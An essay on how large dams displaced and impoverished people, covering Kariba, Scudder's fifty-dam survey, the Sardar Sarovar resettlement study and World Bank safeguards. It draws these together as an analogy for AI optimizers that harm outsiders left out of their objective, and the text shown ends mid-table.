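# Protecting people outside an optimizer's objective: what dam resettlement shows for AI design

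## How large dams harmed people outside their purpose

Large dams store or divert river water, usually for irrigation, electricity, city supply or flood control. By the end of the twentieth century there were more than 45,000, and building them had driven an estimated 40 to 80 million people from their homes. Most of those people had little say in the decision and got little of the water or power. Governments and development banks have since written procedures to protect people displaced by dams, with very mixed results. The record of these procedures matters for the design of artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system that pursues a goal can also harm people whose welfare the goal leaves out.

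### What a dam is built to deliver

The usual definition of a large dam comes from the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), an engineers' association. ICOLD's *Definition of a Large Dam* covers dams at least 15 metres high from the lowest foundation, and dams between 5 and 15 metres high that hold back more than 3 million cubic metres of water. ICOLD's latest census includes more than 62,000 dams, according to its *The History of the World Register of Dams*.

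Much of the general evidence on how large dams affect people comes from the World Commission on Dams, which grew out of a 1997 workshop sponsored by the World Bank and the conservation body IUCN. Its members ranged from Göran Lindahl of the engineering company ABB to Medha Patkar, a campaigner against dams on India's Narmada River. For its report, *Dams and Development* (2000), the commission examined about 1,000 dams, some closely and some only in outline. That is a small fraction of all large dams, so its findings may not hold for every one.

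Large dams brought real benefits, and the case against how dam projects treated people does not depend on denying this. About half of all large dams exist mainly for irrigation, and dams account for perhaps 12 to 16 per cent of the world's food. The Tarbela dam alone generated 28 per cent of Pakistan's electricity.

### Who gains and who loses

The people who benefit from a large dam usually live somewhere else. In the Commission's case studies they were mostly city dwellers, commercial farmers and industries, while the losses fell on subsistence farmers, indigenous peoples and ethnic minorities. Grand Coulee, on the Columbia River in the United States, flooded reservation land and cut off the salmon that Native Americans lived on. It supplied power to a city about 250 kilometres away and water to white settlers' farms.

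Residents of the reservoir site are the most visible losers because their houses and fields are flooded. People downstream keep their houses but lose the seasonal flood that watered their fields and sustained their fisheries. The Bakolori dam in northwestern Nigeria halved average flood levels. The cropped area below it fell by 53 per cent, and a quarter of households gave up dry-season farming. Losses like these appear only after the dam is finished, and they can spread over hundreds of kilometres. The Commission also noted that people downstream lack the bargaining power of people in the reservoir area, who can at least refuse to move.

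In another Nigerian case, the Kano River Project, irrigation water yielded a net benefit of four US cents per 1,000 cubic metres after operating costs. The same volume of water, left to flood the plains downstream, supported farming, fishing and fuelwood worth about $32. A calculation that covered only the project's own fields would show a gain while leaving out the much larger loss to people downstream.

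Dams also harm the host population, the people already living where officials resettle the displaced. They have to share land and water with the newcomers, and they did not choose the dam either. Shortage of land can lead to conflict between the groups. The Kaptai reservoir in Bangladesh covered two-fifths of the Chakma people's farmland. Some 40,000 Chakma left for India, and the conflict over land between Chakma and Bengali settlers had killed 10,000 people by the time the Commission wrote its report.

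### How many people

The Commission's estimate that dams displaced 40 to 80 million people is less certain than the range suggests. Most of the total comes from China and India. China officially reported 10.2 million people displaced by dams between 1950 and 1990, but independent sources thought the true number was much higher and estimated 10 million in the Yangtze valley alone. The Commission used a range of 16 to 38 million for India and gave a combined range of 26 to 58 million for the two countries.

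The low end is the sum of the two low figures. The high end works only if China's total was about 20 million, and the Commission gave no source for that number. The world estimate is 14 to 22 million people higher than the estimate for the two countries. That difference covers all other countries and displacement after 1990, but the Commission did not itemise it.

The Commission itself called these figures "at best only estimates". They exclude people who lost their homes to canals, powerhouses and compensatory nature reserves, as well as everyone who lost a livelihood but kept their home, so the true total could be above the range. The evidence supports "tens of millions" but not a more precise figure.

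The estimate of people affected downstream is larger and even rougher. *Lost in Development's Shadow* (Richter, Postel and colleagues, 2010) puts it at 472 million, six to twelve times the number displaced. According to National Geographic, the researchers combined published studies with population estimates and mapping data. The figure is therefore closer to a count of people exposed to harm than of measured losses.

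### Kariba

The Central African Federation, a short-lived union of three British territories, built the Kariba dam on the Zambezi, between what are now Zambia and Zimbabwe, to supply power to industry, above all the copper mines. The World Bank's annual report for 1955–56 listed its $80 million loan for Kariba as the largest the Bank had yet made for a single project. The dam's lake would cover the home of 57,000 people, the Gwembe Tonga.

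This harm to the Tonga required neither hatred nor ignorance. In *Resisting Modernisation*, the historian Julia Tischler (2011) found from archival records that the Governor of Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, had predicted serious hardship and even deaths as early as 1954. The planners went ahead, reasoning that industry had to grow first and that Africans would benefit later. They saw the losses in the valley as a necessary sacrifice.

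In June 1956 the opposition MP John Rankin asked the British government how high the dam would be, because without the height nobody could be sure that the resettlement land would stay above water. He also asked whether the newcomers would crowd the people already living there. By his account, 2,000 people were already moving. The minister John Hare answered that the height would probably be between 1,570 and 1,590 feet above sea level, and that the factors affecting it were "physical and financial" (Hansard, 15 June 1956).

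That answer explains most of how the harm happened. A reservoir fills to a contour line that engineers and accountants choose, and everyone living below that line has to move. They did not consider the Tonga when they chose it. Hare told the House, "We cannot have the scheme without the results of the scheme."

Cost was hardly the obstacle to treating displaced people better. Rankin proposed paying each displaced taxpayer £42, about a year's wages. The total would have been about £250,000, or 0.2% of the dam's planned cost of £120 million. Hare promised compensation only in cases of "proved need". Nine months later, another MP asked how many people the authorities would move in 1957–58, and at what cost. The Colonial Secretary had to ask the Governor for the answer (Hansard, 13 March 1957).

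Hare had also assured Parliament that no African affected by the resettlement opposed it. In September 1958 villagers with spears resisted an order to leave, and police killed eight of them and injured 22, according to the Colonial Secretary's statement in Hansard for 4 November 1958.

The Kariba Dam produced the electricity its builders wanted. *The Kariba Dam Rehabilitation Project* (Wishart, 2015) puts its output at more than 10,000 gigawatt-hours a year. Yet the World Commission on Dams found that almost four decades after the dam opened, only about one Zimbabwean household in five had electricity.

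### Indifference and force

Some of the harm involved deliberate force, as in the shootings at Kariba, so the word "indifference" describes it only partly. At the Chixoy dam in Guatemala, evictions led to the killing of about 376 Maya Achi people. In Mexico, employees of a river commission set fire to the homes of 21,000 Mazatec people who refused to make way for the Miguel Alemán dam. In India, the authorities filled the Bargi reservoir without warning and submerged 162 villages. The World Commission on Dams concluded that millions of people on every continent had been displaced essentially through official coercion.

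Some of this violence comes from indifference. Once a government has set the date for flooding, a family that stays is an obstacle to the project, and the government can use police to remove them without hating them. But indifference explains the flooding of a village much better than it explains the killing of several hundred people, so it shouldn't be used to explain all of the violence.

The Commission thought that the authorities had often known the social costs and judged the benefits worth them, so ignorance doesn't generally explain the harm either. The authorities usually relied on a balance sheet, approving a project if its expected benefits exceeded its predicted costs. This method measures people's total losses but not how those losses are distributed. When the people who lose are few, poor and far from the capital, their losses may be too small to change the decision even if they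 are counted honestly. In India, tribal peoples were 8 per cent of the population but 40 to 50 per cent of those displaced by development projects. The Commission wanted to replace the balance sheet with negotiation over rights and risks.

Better information alone would probably not have saved the Tonga, because the Governor's prediction was already in the file.

### Optimizers and outsiders

An optimizer is an agency, person or machine that searches for the action that scores best on some objective, the quantity it tries to raise, such as power generated or net benefit. A dam agency that looks for the cheapest way to generate a given amount of power is an optimizer. A side effect is a change that the optimizer causes but its objective does not include.

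Software can fill the same role. In a navigation app that finds drivers the fastest route, the routing system is the optimizer, and its objective is a short journey. The company behind the app is a principal, meaning a party whose instructions or interests the system exists to serve. The driver is both a principal and the user, the person who operates the system directly. Suppose the fastest way across town on a Friday evening is a narrow residential street, and the app sends two thousand cars down it. The families who live there are outsiders, because the system affects them but they are neither its principals nor its users. The noise and danger they face are side effects. Nobody at the company wished them harm, and the app is working as intended.

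At Kariba, the Federation's planners corresponded to the optimizer, the Federation and its industries to the principals, and the Tonga to the outsiders. A dam has no real equivalent of a user.

The physicist Stephen Hawking drew the same comparison in October 2015 while answering questions from the public on Reddit. UPI (2015) reported his remarks on 8 October, and *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted them in full. When a teacher asked how to talk to students about "evil AI", Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He said that the person in charge of a hydroelectric project probably has nothing against ants, but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". He did not want humanity to end up in the ants' position.

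Hawking was talking about a superintelligent machine, but the navigation app shows that a much less powerful system can follow the same pattern. His image of the ants is right about motive but misrepresents the victims. Unlike ants, the Tonga could petition a governor and get a question asked in Parliament, and this made some difference.

A safeguard is a procedure that a project must follow to protect people it might harm, and its value depends on how much it changes what happens to those people, not just what somebody writes about them. On paper, the Tonga had strong protection. The law reserved land for their use, and nobody could take more than a hundred acres of a native reserve for public purposes without the Colonial Secretary's approval. That approval was given, and the Tonga lost the valley even though the safeguard was in force. An order of 1955, which the MP James Johnson raised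 in the same debate as Rankin, had even widened the term "public purposes" to include those of corporations under the Federation's control.

The "24 Points" worked better. The Tonga's own council of chiefs and councillors, with Hezekiah Habanyama as chief councillor, set these conditions in return for cooperating with the move, and the Governor signed them. One condition gave the Tonga the right to return to the shore once the lake had filled, to fish and to farm the fertile strip exposed when the water level drops. On the southern bank, a different colonial government permanently shut the Tonga out of the lakeshore, so they could not fish in the lake. Tischler judged the northern concessions crucial in retrospect. They did not stop the dam or prevent the eight deaths, and the two governments may have differed in other ways that mattered.

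## What happened to displaced people

At most of the dams that researchers have followed up, displaced people ended up with lower living standards than before. Some dams were exceptions, but researchers disagree about how common these are, partly because they used different baselines for comparison.

### Three meanings of "no worse off"

A promise to leave people "no worse off" means little without a baseline to measure against. Suppose a family earned $1,000 a year before a dam displaced it and earns $1,200 fifteen years later. The family is a fifth better off than before. If the neighbours who stayed behind went from $1,000 to $1,800, the family now earns a third less than they do. If the project promised to double the family's income, it is $800 short.

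*Social Impacts of Dam-Induced Displacement and Resettlement* (2018) studies the Gangkouwan dam in China, which opened in 2002. It compares people who had moved nearby, people who had moved far away, and people from similar places that the dam had not affected. The paper concludes that the dam harmed displaced people's incomes. Income rose noticeably in all three groups, but the groups had started at similar levels and differed significantly by the time of the survey. Comparing displaced people's incomes only with what they had earned before would have made the project look beneficial.

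Housing was the main improvement, but other results were worse. Among the older generation of those who moved nearby, unemployment rose from 13.8 to 30.3 per cent, while it fell from 9.2 to 4.2 per cent in the unaffected group. About 48 per cent of people who had moved nearby were satisfied with their lives, as were 59 per cent of those who had moved far away and received more land, compared with 93 per cent of the unaffected group.

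These figures come from only 256 people. Interviewers questioned whoever they could find in the villages and asked them to recall conditions from more than a decade earlier. Many villagers worked in cities, so the survey probably missed some of the people who had coped best. Even so, the difference in satisfaction seems too large to be entirely due to sampling.

A project's own promises can be a stricter baseline than people's conditions before the project. The programmes attached to the Nam Theun 2 dam in Laos aimed to improve on those conditions, but their goals remained unmet after the dam's completion in 2010, according to International Rivers' *Large Dams Just Aren’t Worth the Cost*, an opinion piece that a campaign group republished. The goals could be unmet even if every family there were somewhat better off than before. The weakness of this baseline is that the project's owners write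 the promises and can make them easy to meet by promising very little.

### Scudder's fifty dams

The broadest comparison of outcomes comes from Thayer Scudder, an anthropologist who began studying the Gwembe Tonga of Kariba in 1956 and later sat on the World Commission on Dams. For *The Future of Large Dams* (2005), he surveyed 50 dams that had together displaced about 1.5 million people. He reached a conclusion about living standards at 44 of them. They had improved at 3, returned to their earlier level at 5 and worsened at 36.

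Scudder picked dams with enough data, so the 50 are not a random sample, and they account for only about 2 to 4 per cent of the people whom dams had displaced worldwide. The sample could overstate the harm, because researchers may prefer to write about disasters, or understate it, because dams with decent records may also have had agencies that paid some attention to the people they moved. Scudder coded the cases alone, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified them the same way. Each dam counts once, however many people it displaced, so "36 of 44" is a share of dams, not of people.

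None of this seems enough to reverse the main finding. Even if the remaining six dams had turned out well, living standards would still have fallen at 36 of 50. A second coder would have had to overturn about a third of the negative verdicts to produce an even split.

Scudder counts 10 positive cases instead of 8 in his cross-tabulations, which compare outcomes with project features. The larger number includes some recoveries that the project did not cause. For example, displaced people might be better off than before because a nearby city is booming, not because of the resettlement programme.

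Scudder also divided the dams into three periods and found no significant improvement from one to the next. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because so few dams succeeded. If 1 of 15 dams had succeeded in the first period and 5 of 15 in the last, even that fivefold improvement would not be statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. So his data rule out only a dramatic improvement.

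The same caution applies to Scudder's finding that outcomes did not differ significantly between dams with and without World Bank support. The Bank may have taken on harder projects or worked with more careful governments, and either would distort the comparison. Scudder also recorded how the projects handled staffing, money, responsibility, participation and land, and these records explain more about why resettlement failed than the Bank's presence does.

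Later reviews found much the same pattern. *Resettlement from large dams* (Skinner, 2019) summarises a review by the FutureDAMS research programme of journal articles going back to the early 1970s. The overwhelming majority of these articles described bad or inadequate outcomes. International lenders had kept revising their safeguards since the 1990s, but the reviewers found no published confirmation that displaced people had fared better as a result. *The Impacts on Livelihoods and Social Capital from Dam-Induced Resettlement* (Minardi, 2019), a meta-analysis of peer-reviewed articles, also describes the changes after resettlement as often negative. These reviews don't independently confirm Scudder's findings, because they draw on much of the same kind of literature and inherit its choice of cases. Skinner urged researchers to look for components of resettlement that had worked instead of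 describing further failures.

### Recoveries and relapses

In *Involuntary Resettlement* (2000), the World Bank's own evaluators found some clear successes among eight projects in six countries. A larger share of these projects were troubled than in the Bank's dam lending as a whole. The best results came from the Shuikou dam in China, which displaced about 84,000 people. Their incomes had returned to the earlier level by 1994 and rose by 44 per cent by 1996, nearly twice the growth among people who had not moved.

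Local officials at Shuikou had planned for three-quarters of the displaced to go on farming. When the land could not support that many, they developed fisheries, orchards and small factories, and three-quarters ended up making a living in other ways. But Shuikou was near a rapidly industrialising coast, which helps any employment scheme. The Yantan dam is a better test because it was in a remote region without such a boom. Incomes rose there too, though more slowly, and the government gave families a grain ration until they reached the target.

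At Kedung Ombo in Indonesia, displaced people recovered largely despite the government's resettlement plan. The government expected 90 per cent of the 24,000 people displaced to move to other islands, but only a quarter did. About 60 per cent resettled themselves around the reservoir, and many found jobs in nearby towns. Their incomes rose rapidly because the economy of central Java was growing fast. Some who followed the plan were still waiting for their oil palm seedlings 12 years later. An evaluator who compared only average incomes before and after resettlement could have wrongly concluded that the programme had succeeded.

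The date of a survey can matter as much as the baseline. The Nangbeto dam in Togo forced 7,600 people to move to thinly populated land in 1987, and for a time the resettlement looked successful. Then newcomers arrived and the population grew, until farmers no longer had enough land to rest their fields between crops. Yields and incomes fell, and the agency in charge did not notice for years. At Upper Krishna in India, by contrast, incomes began to rise only after a long decline. Skinner reported that some measures of well-being shift over 10 to 20 years, and that some families may benefit only in the second generation. This is a poor defence of a project, even if it describes recovery fairly, because the people who bear the losses may die before their children benefit.

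The Bank's evaluators wanted future projects to aim to raise displaced people's incomes, not just restore them. In a growing economy, a family that takes ten years to regain its old income has fallen behind people who never had to move.

### The Sardar Sarovar survey

The main evidence against the gloomy view comes from Gujarat, in western India. Officials there resettled families from the reservoir of the Sardar Sarovar dam, mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s, and the state promised each adult man five acres of land. In *Are Resettled Oustees from the Sardar Sarovar Dam Project Better off Today* ("oustees" is the Indian term for displaced people), Swaminathan Aiyar and Neeraj Kaushal (2018) examined how these families were doing about three decades later. Aiyar is a newspaper columnist and a fellow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Kaushal teaches social policy at Columbia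 University.

In May and June 2017 their survey firm interviewed 401 resettled households in 25 large villages. It also interviewed 401 households in four villages that the reservoir would only partly cover, whose homes stood high enough for them to stay. A third group of 402 households lived in nine "interior" villages within 15 to 20 kilometres. Interviewers asked about possessions, housing, farming and access to services. These are some of the results, as percentages of households:

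| | Resettled | Partly submerged villages | Interior villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 65 | 31 | 48 |
| Mobile phone | 88 | 59 | 75 |
| Refrigerator | 16 | 14 | 21 |
| Owns and farms land | 83 | 65 | 58 |
| Electricity | 95 | 71 | 93 |
| Running water | 46 | 37 | 65 |
| Access to a school | 99 | 51 | 77 |
| Access to a public health centre | 37 | 13 | 41 |
| Access to a hospital | 14 | 4 | 30 |

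The resettled families are better off than their former neighbours on every measure. Compared with the interior villages, they do better on land, phones and schools but worse on water and health care. Aiyar and Kaushal put the interior results in an appendix because a state mining company had built facilities near two of those villages, and the Sardar Sarovar project had supplied drinking water and other services to three more. This is a good reason to distrust the interior villages as a guide to life without the dam. It also means that the project brought water to some people it had never displaced, while more than half of the resettled households in the survey still had no running water.

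The partly submerged villages are a flawed comparison group because the reservoir was taking their low-lying land. If the dam made the people who stayed poorer, the comparison overstates how well the resettled families did. Neither group shows how people would have lived without the dam.

There is also no record of how the groups compared before the move. In 2017, 59 per cent of the resettled respondents could read, against 31 per cent of those who had stayed. Better access to schools may have caused some of that difference, or the difference may have existed before the move. Aiyar and Kaushal therefore compared the two groups separately among literate and illiterate respondents. The gaps in favour of resettlement were largest among the illiterate, which Aiyar and Kaushal took as a sign that resettlement had helped the vulnerable most. Among the literate, several gaps vanished or reversed.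 For example, 40 per cent of those who had stayed owned a refrigerator, against 19 per cent of the resettled. But the few literate people in the partly submerged villages may have been a local elite, so this comparison may also be biased.

There were only four partly submerged villages, so a good road or a bad well in one of them could shift the results for a large part of the group. The published margins of error are calculated as if the 401 households were unrelated, so they are probably too narrow.

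Two researchers who had worked with the movement against the Narmada dams, Shripad Dharmadhikary and Nandini Oza, replied in the Indian journal that published the study. *Resettled Gujarat Narmada oustees 'lack' proper housing, health facilities* (Shah, 2019) describes their objections. The most important was that the survey counted things people buy. Villagers by the river grew their own food, fished, and built houses from forest timber with shared labour, so they could live reasonably well while buying little. The interviewers never asked about boats, which people around the reservoir use for fishing and paid transport. Villagers had also farmed forest land without legal title. With that land included, the average household had worked 9.2 acres, compared with the five acres the state offered. Aiyar and Kaushal said the resettled families had better canal irrigation but gave no measurement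 of it.

This objection is strong against the figures for phones and bicycles but much weaker against those for schools, which forest and river cannot replace. On services, Dharmadhikary and Oza made a different argument, asking whether the resettlement could be called a success if so many households still lacked health care, solid housing and running water after more than 30 years and very large public spending. An article on Scroll.in made a similar point about drinking water, which only 45 per cent of resettled households had, compared with 33 per cent of their neighbours. Here the critics had switched from comparing resettled households with their neighbours to comparing them with what a resettlement programme should have achieved by then.

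The survey also asked resettled people whether they would swap their present land for the amount they used to have, on the unsubmerged part of their old village. Of those asked, 54 per cent said yes and 30 per cent said no. Aiyar and Kaushal attribute this largely to nostalgia and attachment to ancestral land, because people in the forest were materially worse off. That inference holds only if their list of possessions captures material welfare, which their critics dispute. Attachment to a place also matters, because if people would give up what they received to get back what they lost, the compensation fell short by their own judgement.

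Still, people who had never moved were divided about leaving. In the partly submerged villages, 31 per cent said they would accept the government's package and leave, while 53 per cent said they would not. In the interior villages, 52 per cent said they would accept it. Many people wanted land, schools and a road, and some were willing to move for them, a choice the families from the reservoir did not have.

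The social results were mixed too. Of the resettled respondents, 57 per cent said they had adjusted well and faced no discrimination, while 24 per cent disagreed. Forty-four per cent sometimes felt cut off and uprooted. In *Moving Beyond Economic Analysis*, Sikka (2020) drew on interviews, focus groups and observation at resettlement sites in Gujarat and reported increased violence against women, as well as drunkenness and bootlegging. Such fieldwork can reveal harms that a list of possessions misses, but not how common they are.

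Aiyar later wrote in Swaminomics' *Medha Patkar was wrong on Narmada project* that land in the resettlement areas cost up to 3 million rupees an acre by 2019. At that price, a five-acre plot would be worth 15 million rupees, a fortune for a farming family. But that price is the top of the range, and younger sons who were under 18 at the cut-off date received no land.

The survey refutes the strongest predictions of the dam's opponents, since most resettled families had kept their land and few had become labourers. But Aiyar and Kaushal chose Gujarat partly because it had the best reputation of the three states that resettled people from this reservoir. They did not survey Madhya Pradesh, where most of the displaced families came from. Their result is compatible with Scudder's finding of a few successes among many failures.

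### What caused the losses

People near a dam may be poor because of the dam, or because governments tend to build dams in certain kinds of places. In *Dams*, Duflo and Pande (2007) tried to separate these explanations for India. They used river slope as an instrumental variable, since it affects where dams are built but should not otherwise affect poverty. Irrigation dams need a river with a moderate slope because water won't flow through canals on flat ground and erodes them on steep ground.

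Duflo and Pande predicted how many dams each district would have from the slope of its rivers, the growth in dams across India and its state's share of dams in 1970. They then tested whether poverty changed differently in districts with more predicted dams. The prediction should not reflect the political and economic reasons for putting a dam in a particular place, because nobody chooses the slope of a river.

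Using poverty data for 374 Indian districts between 1973 and 1999, Duflo and Pande estimated that each dam raised rural poverty by 0.77 per cent in its own district and lowered it by about 0.15 per cent in each district downstream. Over the period, the average district gained five dams of its own and ten upstream, which implies a net rise in poverty of 2.35 per cent (5 × 0.77 − 10 × 0.15). Poverty fell by 23 per cent over the same years, so it might have fallen about a tenth further without the dams. This calculation leaves out any statewide benefits, such as cheaper food.

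The poverty estimate is not robust. When Duflo and Pande allowed for the possibility that poverty was already following a different trend in districts suited to dams, the estimated effect in the dam's own district dropped from 0.77 to 0.25 per cent. The margin of error then extended from a clear fall in poverty to a rise of more than 1.5 per cent. With only five years of poverty data, they could not distinguish a dam's effect from a trend that was already under way.

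Palmer-Jones (2022), in *What should we say of Dams who mainly 'metrics' mastered*, could not reproduce most of Duflo and Pande's published tables, though without the original code he couldn't tell whether the fault lay in his data or theirs. He also found errors in the river-slope data and objected to counting all dams equally when a few very large ones hold most of the water. In his own analysis, he found benefits downstream, where the land suited irrigation, and no discernible loss of farm output in the dam's own district. Duflo and Pande had also found no significant effect on farm output there. He did not re-test their poverty estimate, but it relies on the same slope data, so it loses much of its support if he is right about the errors.

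Even a perfect version of this study would provide little evidence about displaced people in particular. An average district had about 1.5 million inhabitants, while estimates of the number displaced by a typical Indian dam range from 13,000 to about 31,000, or 1 to 2 per cent of the district, so the district average mostly reflects people who kept their homes. Some of them may have suffered because officials restricted their use of water to fill the reservoir, and harvests in these districts did become more sensitive to drought. The study also provides evidence about institutions, since the estimated rise in poverty was only half as large in districts where colonial tax collection had not run through landlords. Duflo and Pande suggested that people there were better able to organise and demand compensation.

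They also found that poverty was already rising while dams were being built. A household survey taken at that stage would record a baseline that the project had already lowered, so a later return to that baseline would look like full recovery.

The evidence that most recorded resettlements left people poorer is much stronger than the evidence about which protections would have prevented this. To measure the effects of displacement, researchers would need to survey families before a dam begins to affect them, survey similar families beyond its reach, and follow both groups for decades, including those who move away. Even that would not show whether a safeguard helped, which would require comparing displacement with and without the safeguard. Scudder's comparison of dams with and without World Bank support is the closest to such a test, but it is crude.

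## Written rules and the bodies that carry them out

The World Bank adopted its first rules on resettlement in 1980 and has revised them several times, mostly to make them stricter. Nobody has shown that displaced people are better off as a result, partly because the Bank rarely measured how they were doing. Another reason is that the rules depended on agencies that often lacked the staff, money or authority to follow them.

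### The World Bank's rules since 1980

Before 1980, the World Bank left resettlement to the governments that borrowed from it. Its loan documents dealt mainly with acquiring land, paying compensation and getting people out of the area on time, according to the Bank's *Early Experience with Involuntary Resettlement* (1993). In February 1980, the Bank became the first international organisation to adopt a resettlement policy. Cernea discussed his part in creating it in *A Historic Landmark in Development* (2011).

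Under the 1980 policy, projects had to avoid or minimise displacement. People who had to move should share in the project's benefits and have an income at least as high as before, and preferably higher. The Bank wrote these rules, but the borrowing government was responsible for carrying them out, including finding the land, with the Bank's support.

The 1990 version, Operational Directive 4.30, turned these aims into requirements that Bank staff could check. A borrower had to produce a resettlement plan with a timetable and a budget, and to pay people the full replacement cost of their losses before moving them.

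Under the 2001 version, Operational Policy 4.12, the borrower did not have to pay people for land they lived on without a legal claim, but it had to help them resettle if they had arrived before a cut-off date. The policy also required living standards to return at least to their level before the move or before the project began, whichever was higher. Using the higher level matters because, as Duflo and Pande's figures for India suggest, people near a dam can start getting poorer while it is still being built.

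The current standard is ESS5, the fifth of ten in the World Bank's *Environmental and Social Framework* (2016). It applies to projects that the Bank took up from October 2018 onwards. ESS5 keeps the 2001 baseline but covers only losses that result directly from taking land or restricting its use. People harmed downstream, such as a fisherman 50 kilometres below a dam whose catch collapses because the floods have stopped, fall under the general standard on risk assessment instead. They are the largest group that dams harm, and this standard protects them less, because the borrower has to compensate for remaining harm only where this is technically and financially feasible.

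Campaigners disagreed about whether ESS5 was an improvement. Inclusive Development International's *World Bank Safeguards* calls it a significant advance, mainly because it prohibits forced evictions, even of people without legal title. EarthRights International's *World Bank's New Environmental and Social Framework Is a Huge Step Backward* objects that borrowers can now present a resettlement plan after the Bank approves a project, as long as they do so before displacing anyone. This is a serious loss, since a lender has most influence over a government before it agrees to the loan. But the older rule was weak in practice. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, found that less than a third of the projects likely to displace people between 2004 and 2013 had a full plan at approval. Most had only a "framework", in which the borrower promised to follow Bank policy without committing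 to specific actions or a budget. The Bank replied that many of these projects never displaced anyone.

In January 2026 the Bank issued new interim instructions to staff, and in June it decided to merge its three complaint bodies (World Bank, 2026), but it left the text of ESS5 unchanged. The instructions, titled *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* (World Bank, 2026), require staff to place every project in one of four risk classes. In the two higher classes, a manager who supervises the Bank's environmental and social specialists has to clear the main safeguard documents. In the two lower classes, the specialist on the project team clears them. If staff underestimate the risk at the start and wrongly place a project in one of the lower two classes, the manager doesn't have to clear its documents until someone corrects the rating.

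The Bank's rules have spread to other development banks, commercial lenders and export credit agencies, as Price describes in *The resettlement policy paradox*. The International Finance Corporation, the Bank's arm for lending to companies, has separate standards, which it began revising in 2025 for the first time since 2012, according to the Bank Information Center's *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?*. More than 100 private banks and 32 export credit agencies rely on those standards, according to Inclusive Development International's *A Stronger Sustainability Framework at the International Finance Corporation*, so changing them could affect many projects that the Bank does not finance.

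### India's laws of 1894 and 2013

A lender's rules bind only the projects it pays for. People affected by other projects depend on national law. Forced Migration Review, reporting on a research project that ran from 1997 to 2001, judged that national legal systems did not provide adequately for people displaced by development.

India's law at that time was the British-era Land Acquisition Act of 1894. Officials could take land for a "public purpose" if they paid the owner its market value and a supplement because the sale was compulsory, which Parliament raised from 15 to 30 per cent in 1984. Owners could object, but the government decided whether to accept their objections. The Act did not require anyone to resettle displaced people. A labourer who worked in another man's fields lost his living when the reservoir covered them, and he had no claim under the Act. Some states and tribunals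 promised more for particular projects, such as the five acres for families displaced by the Sardar Sarovar reservoir in Gujarat.

The Right to Fair Compensation and Transparency in Land Acquisition, Rehabilitation and Resettlement Act of 2013 replaced the old law on 1 January 2014. It raised compensation to twice the market value in towns and up to four times in the countryside. Tenants and labourers who have worked in the area for three years now count as affected families and have their own rights to resettlement. Officials normally have to arrange a social impact assessment before acquiring land. A private company needs the consent of 80 per cent of the affected landowning families, and a public–private partnership needs 70 per cent.

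Two of these protections often do not apply to dams. The consent thresholds do not apply when the government builds a project for itself, as it usually does with large dams, although village assemblies or local councils have to consent in specially protected tribal areas. An irrigation project that already needs an environmental assessment is also exempt from the social one. The Act also has some rules specifically for dams. Officials have to finish resettlement six months before the reservoir floods the land. Families who lose farmland to an irrigation project should, "as far as possible", get at least one acre in the newly irrigated area, a fifth of what Gujarat had promised.

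The national government also weakened the new law almost at once, with a December 2014 ordinance that exempted several kinds of project from the consent and assessment rules. The ordinance lapsed in 2015, but several states, including Gujarat, then passed exemptions of their own. Anyone using the 2013 Act to judge protection in India therefore has to check which parts still apply to that kind of project in that state.

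### What the Bank found when it checked

In 1993 the World Bank's evaluators tried to find out whether the Bank's guidelines had improved the results of resettlement. They could not tell, because hardly any completed projects had data on incomes, which they regarded as the decisive measure. They commissioned surveys at four projects in Ghana, India and Thailand. All four had begun before the 1980 guidelines, so the surveys show how resettlement went without them.

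Incomes had risen at two of the four projects. At the Thai dam this was mostly luck, because a new all-weather road towards Burma brought trade. The resettlement programme itself raised incomes only at an irrigation project in Maharashtra, where it gave people irrigated land. Officials there accepted only about half of the affected families as eligible. At an irrigation project in neighbouring Karnataka, the government had agreed to provide farmland but provided none. Landowners there became landless, and people who had worked for them lost their jobs.

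The evaluators thought that the guidelines covered the right subjects but that borrowers and staff did not always implement them. In India, which had more resettlement projects than any other country, borrowers and staff had seldom applied the guidelines. The evaluators called the Indian record unacceptable and recommended that the Bank stop financing projects involving resettlement where a government had shown no commitment to the guidelines.

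Twenty-two years later the Bank admitted to much the same problems. In a press release from the World Bank (2015), its president, Jim Yong Kim, said the Bank had not supervised resettlement or implemented resettlement plans well enough, and had no strong system for tracking whether anyone followed its policies. Kim was responding to the press and to internal reviews, two of which the Bank had completed in May 2012 and June 2014. ICIJ (2015) reported that the statement came five days after its journalists had sent the Bank detailed questions. The journalists estimated that Bank-funded projects had physically or economically displaced 3.4 million people between 2004 and 2013.

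International Rivers' *Dammed, Displaced and Forgotten* gives figures from the internal review. In 2009 the Bank had 747 active projects involving resettlement and knew how many people were affected for only 204 of them. Staff had rated just 30 per cent of its resettlement projects as high-risk, so senior specialists did not properly review most of the rest. In more than 60 per cent of cases where a borrower had prepared a full resettlement plan, the files did not record what had become of the displaced people. International Rivers campaigns against dams, but its account fits a passage from the review quoted by Human Rights Watch (2015), where the reviewers reported "sizeable gaps in information" and said that the Bank had particularly failed women and indigenous peoples.

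Kim promised a new database, more training and money for the staff who worked on safeguards. Eighty-five organisations and experts wrote to him that the plan did not address the failures his own reviewers had found. The Bank has since added an accreditation scheme for specialists and a system that records how borrowers perform. But when the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group planned a study of the 2016 framework in *Implementing the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework* (2024), it had no usable data set for the 1,546 projects it had to examine and would have to build one first. It also noted that the Bank had made less progress on earlier evaluators' recommendation to add indicators of social outcomes to its projects.

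So the lack of a measured improvement since 1980 is weak evidence that the rules did nothing. A moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed, especially as Scudder's comparison of dams with and without Bank support could have detected only a large one. The lack of a measured improvement is stronger evidence about the Bank's priorities. The Bank did not know how many people it had displaced, so it could not know whether it was keeping its promise to restore their incomes, and none of the policy revisions between 1980 and 2001 changed that.

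### Capacity, money and responsibility

To explain why so many resettlements failed, Scudder (2005), in *A Comparative Survey of Dam-induced Resettlement in 50 Cases*, compared outcomes with the way each project had organised and paid for the work. These were the clearest patterns:

| Feature of the resettlement | Dams | Ended well | Ended badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major lack of capacity | 27 | 0 | 27 |
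| Inadequate funds | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| Project authority shared the duty with other government units | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Project authority alone responsible | 8 | 5 | 3 |

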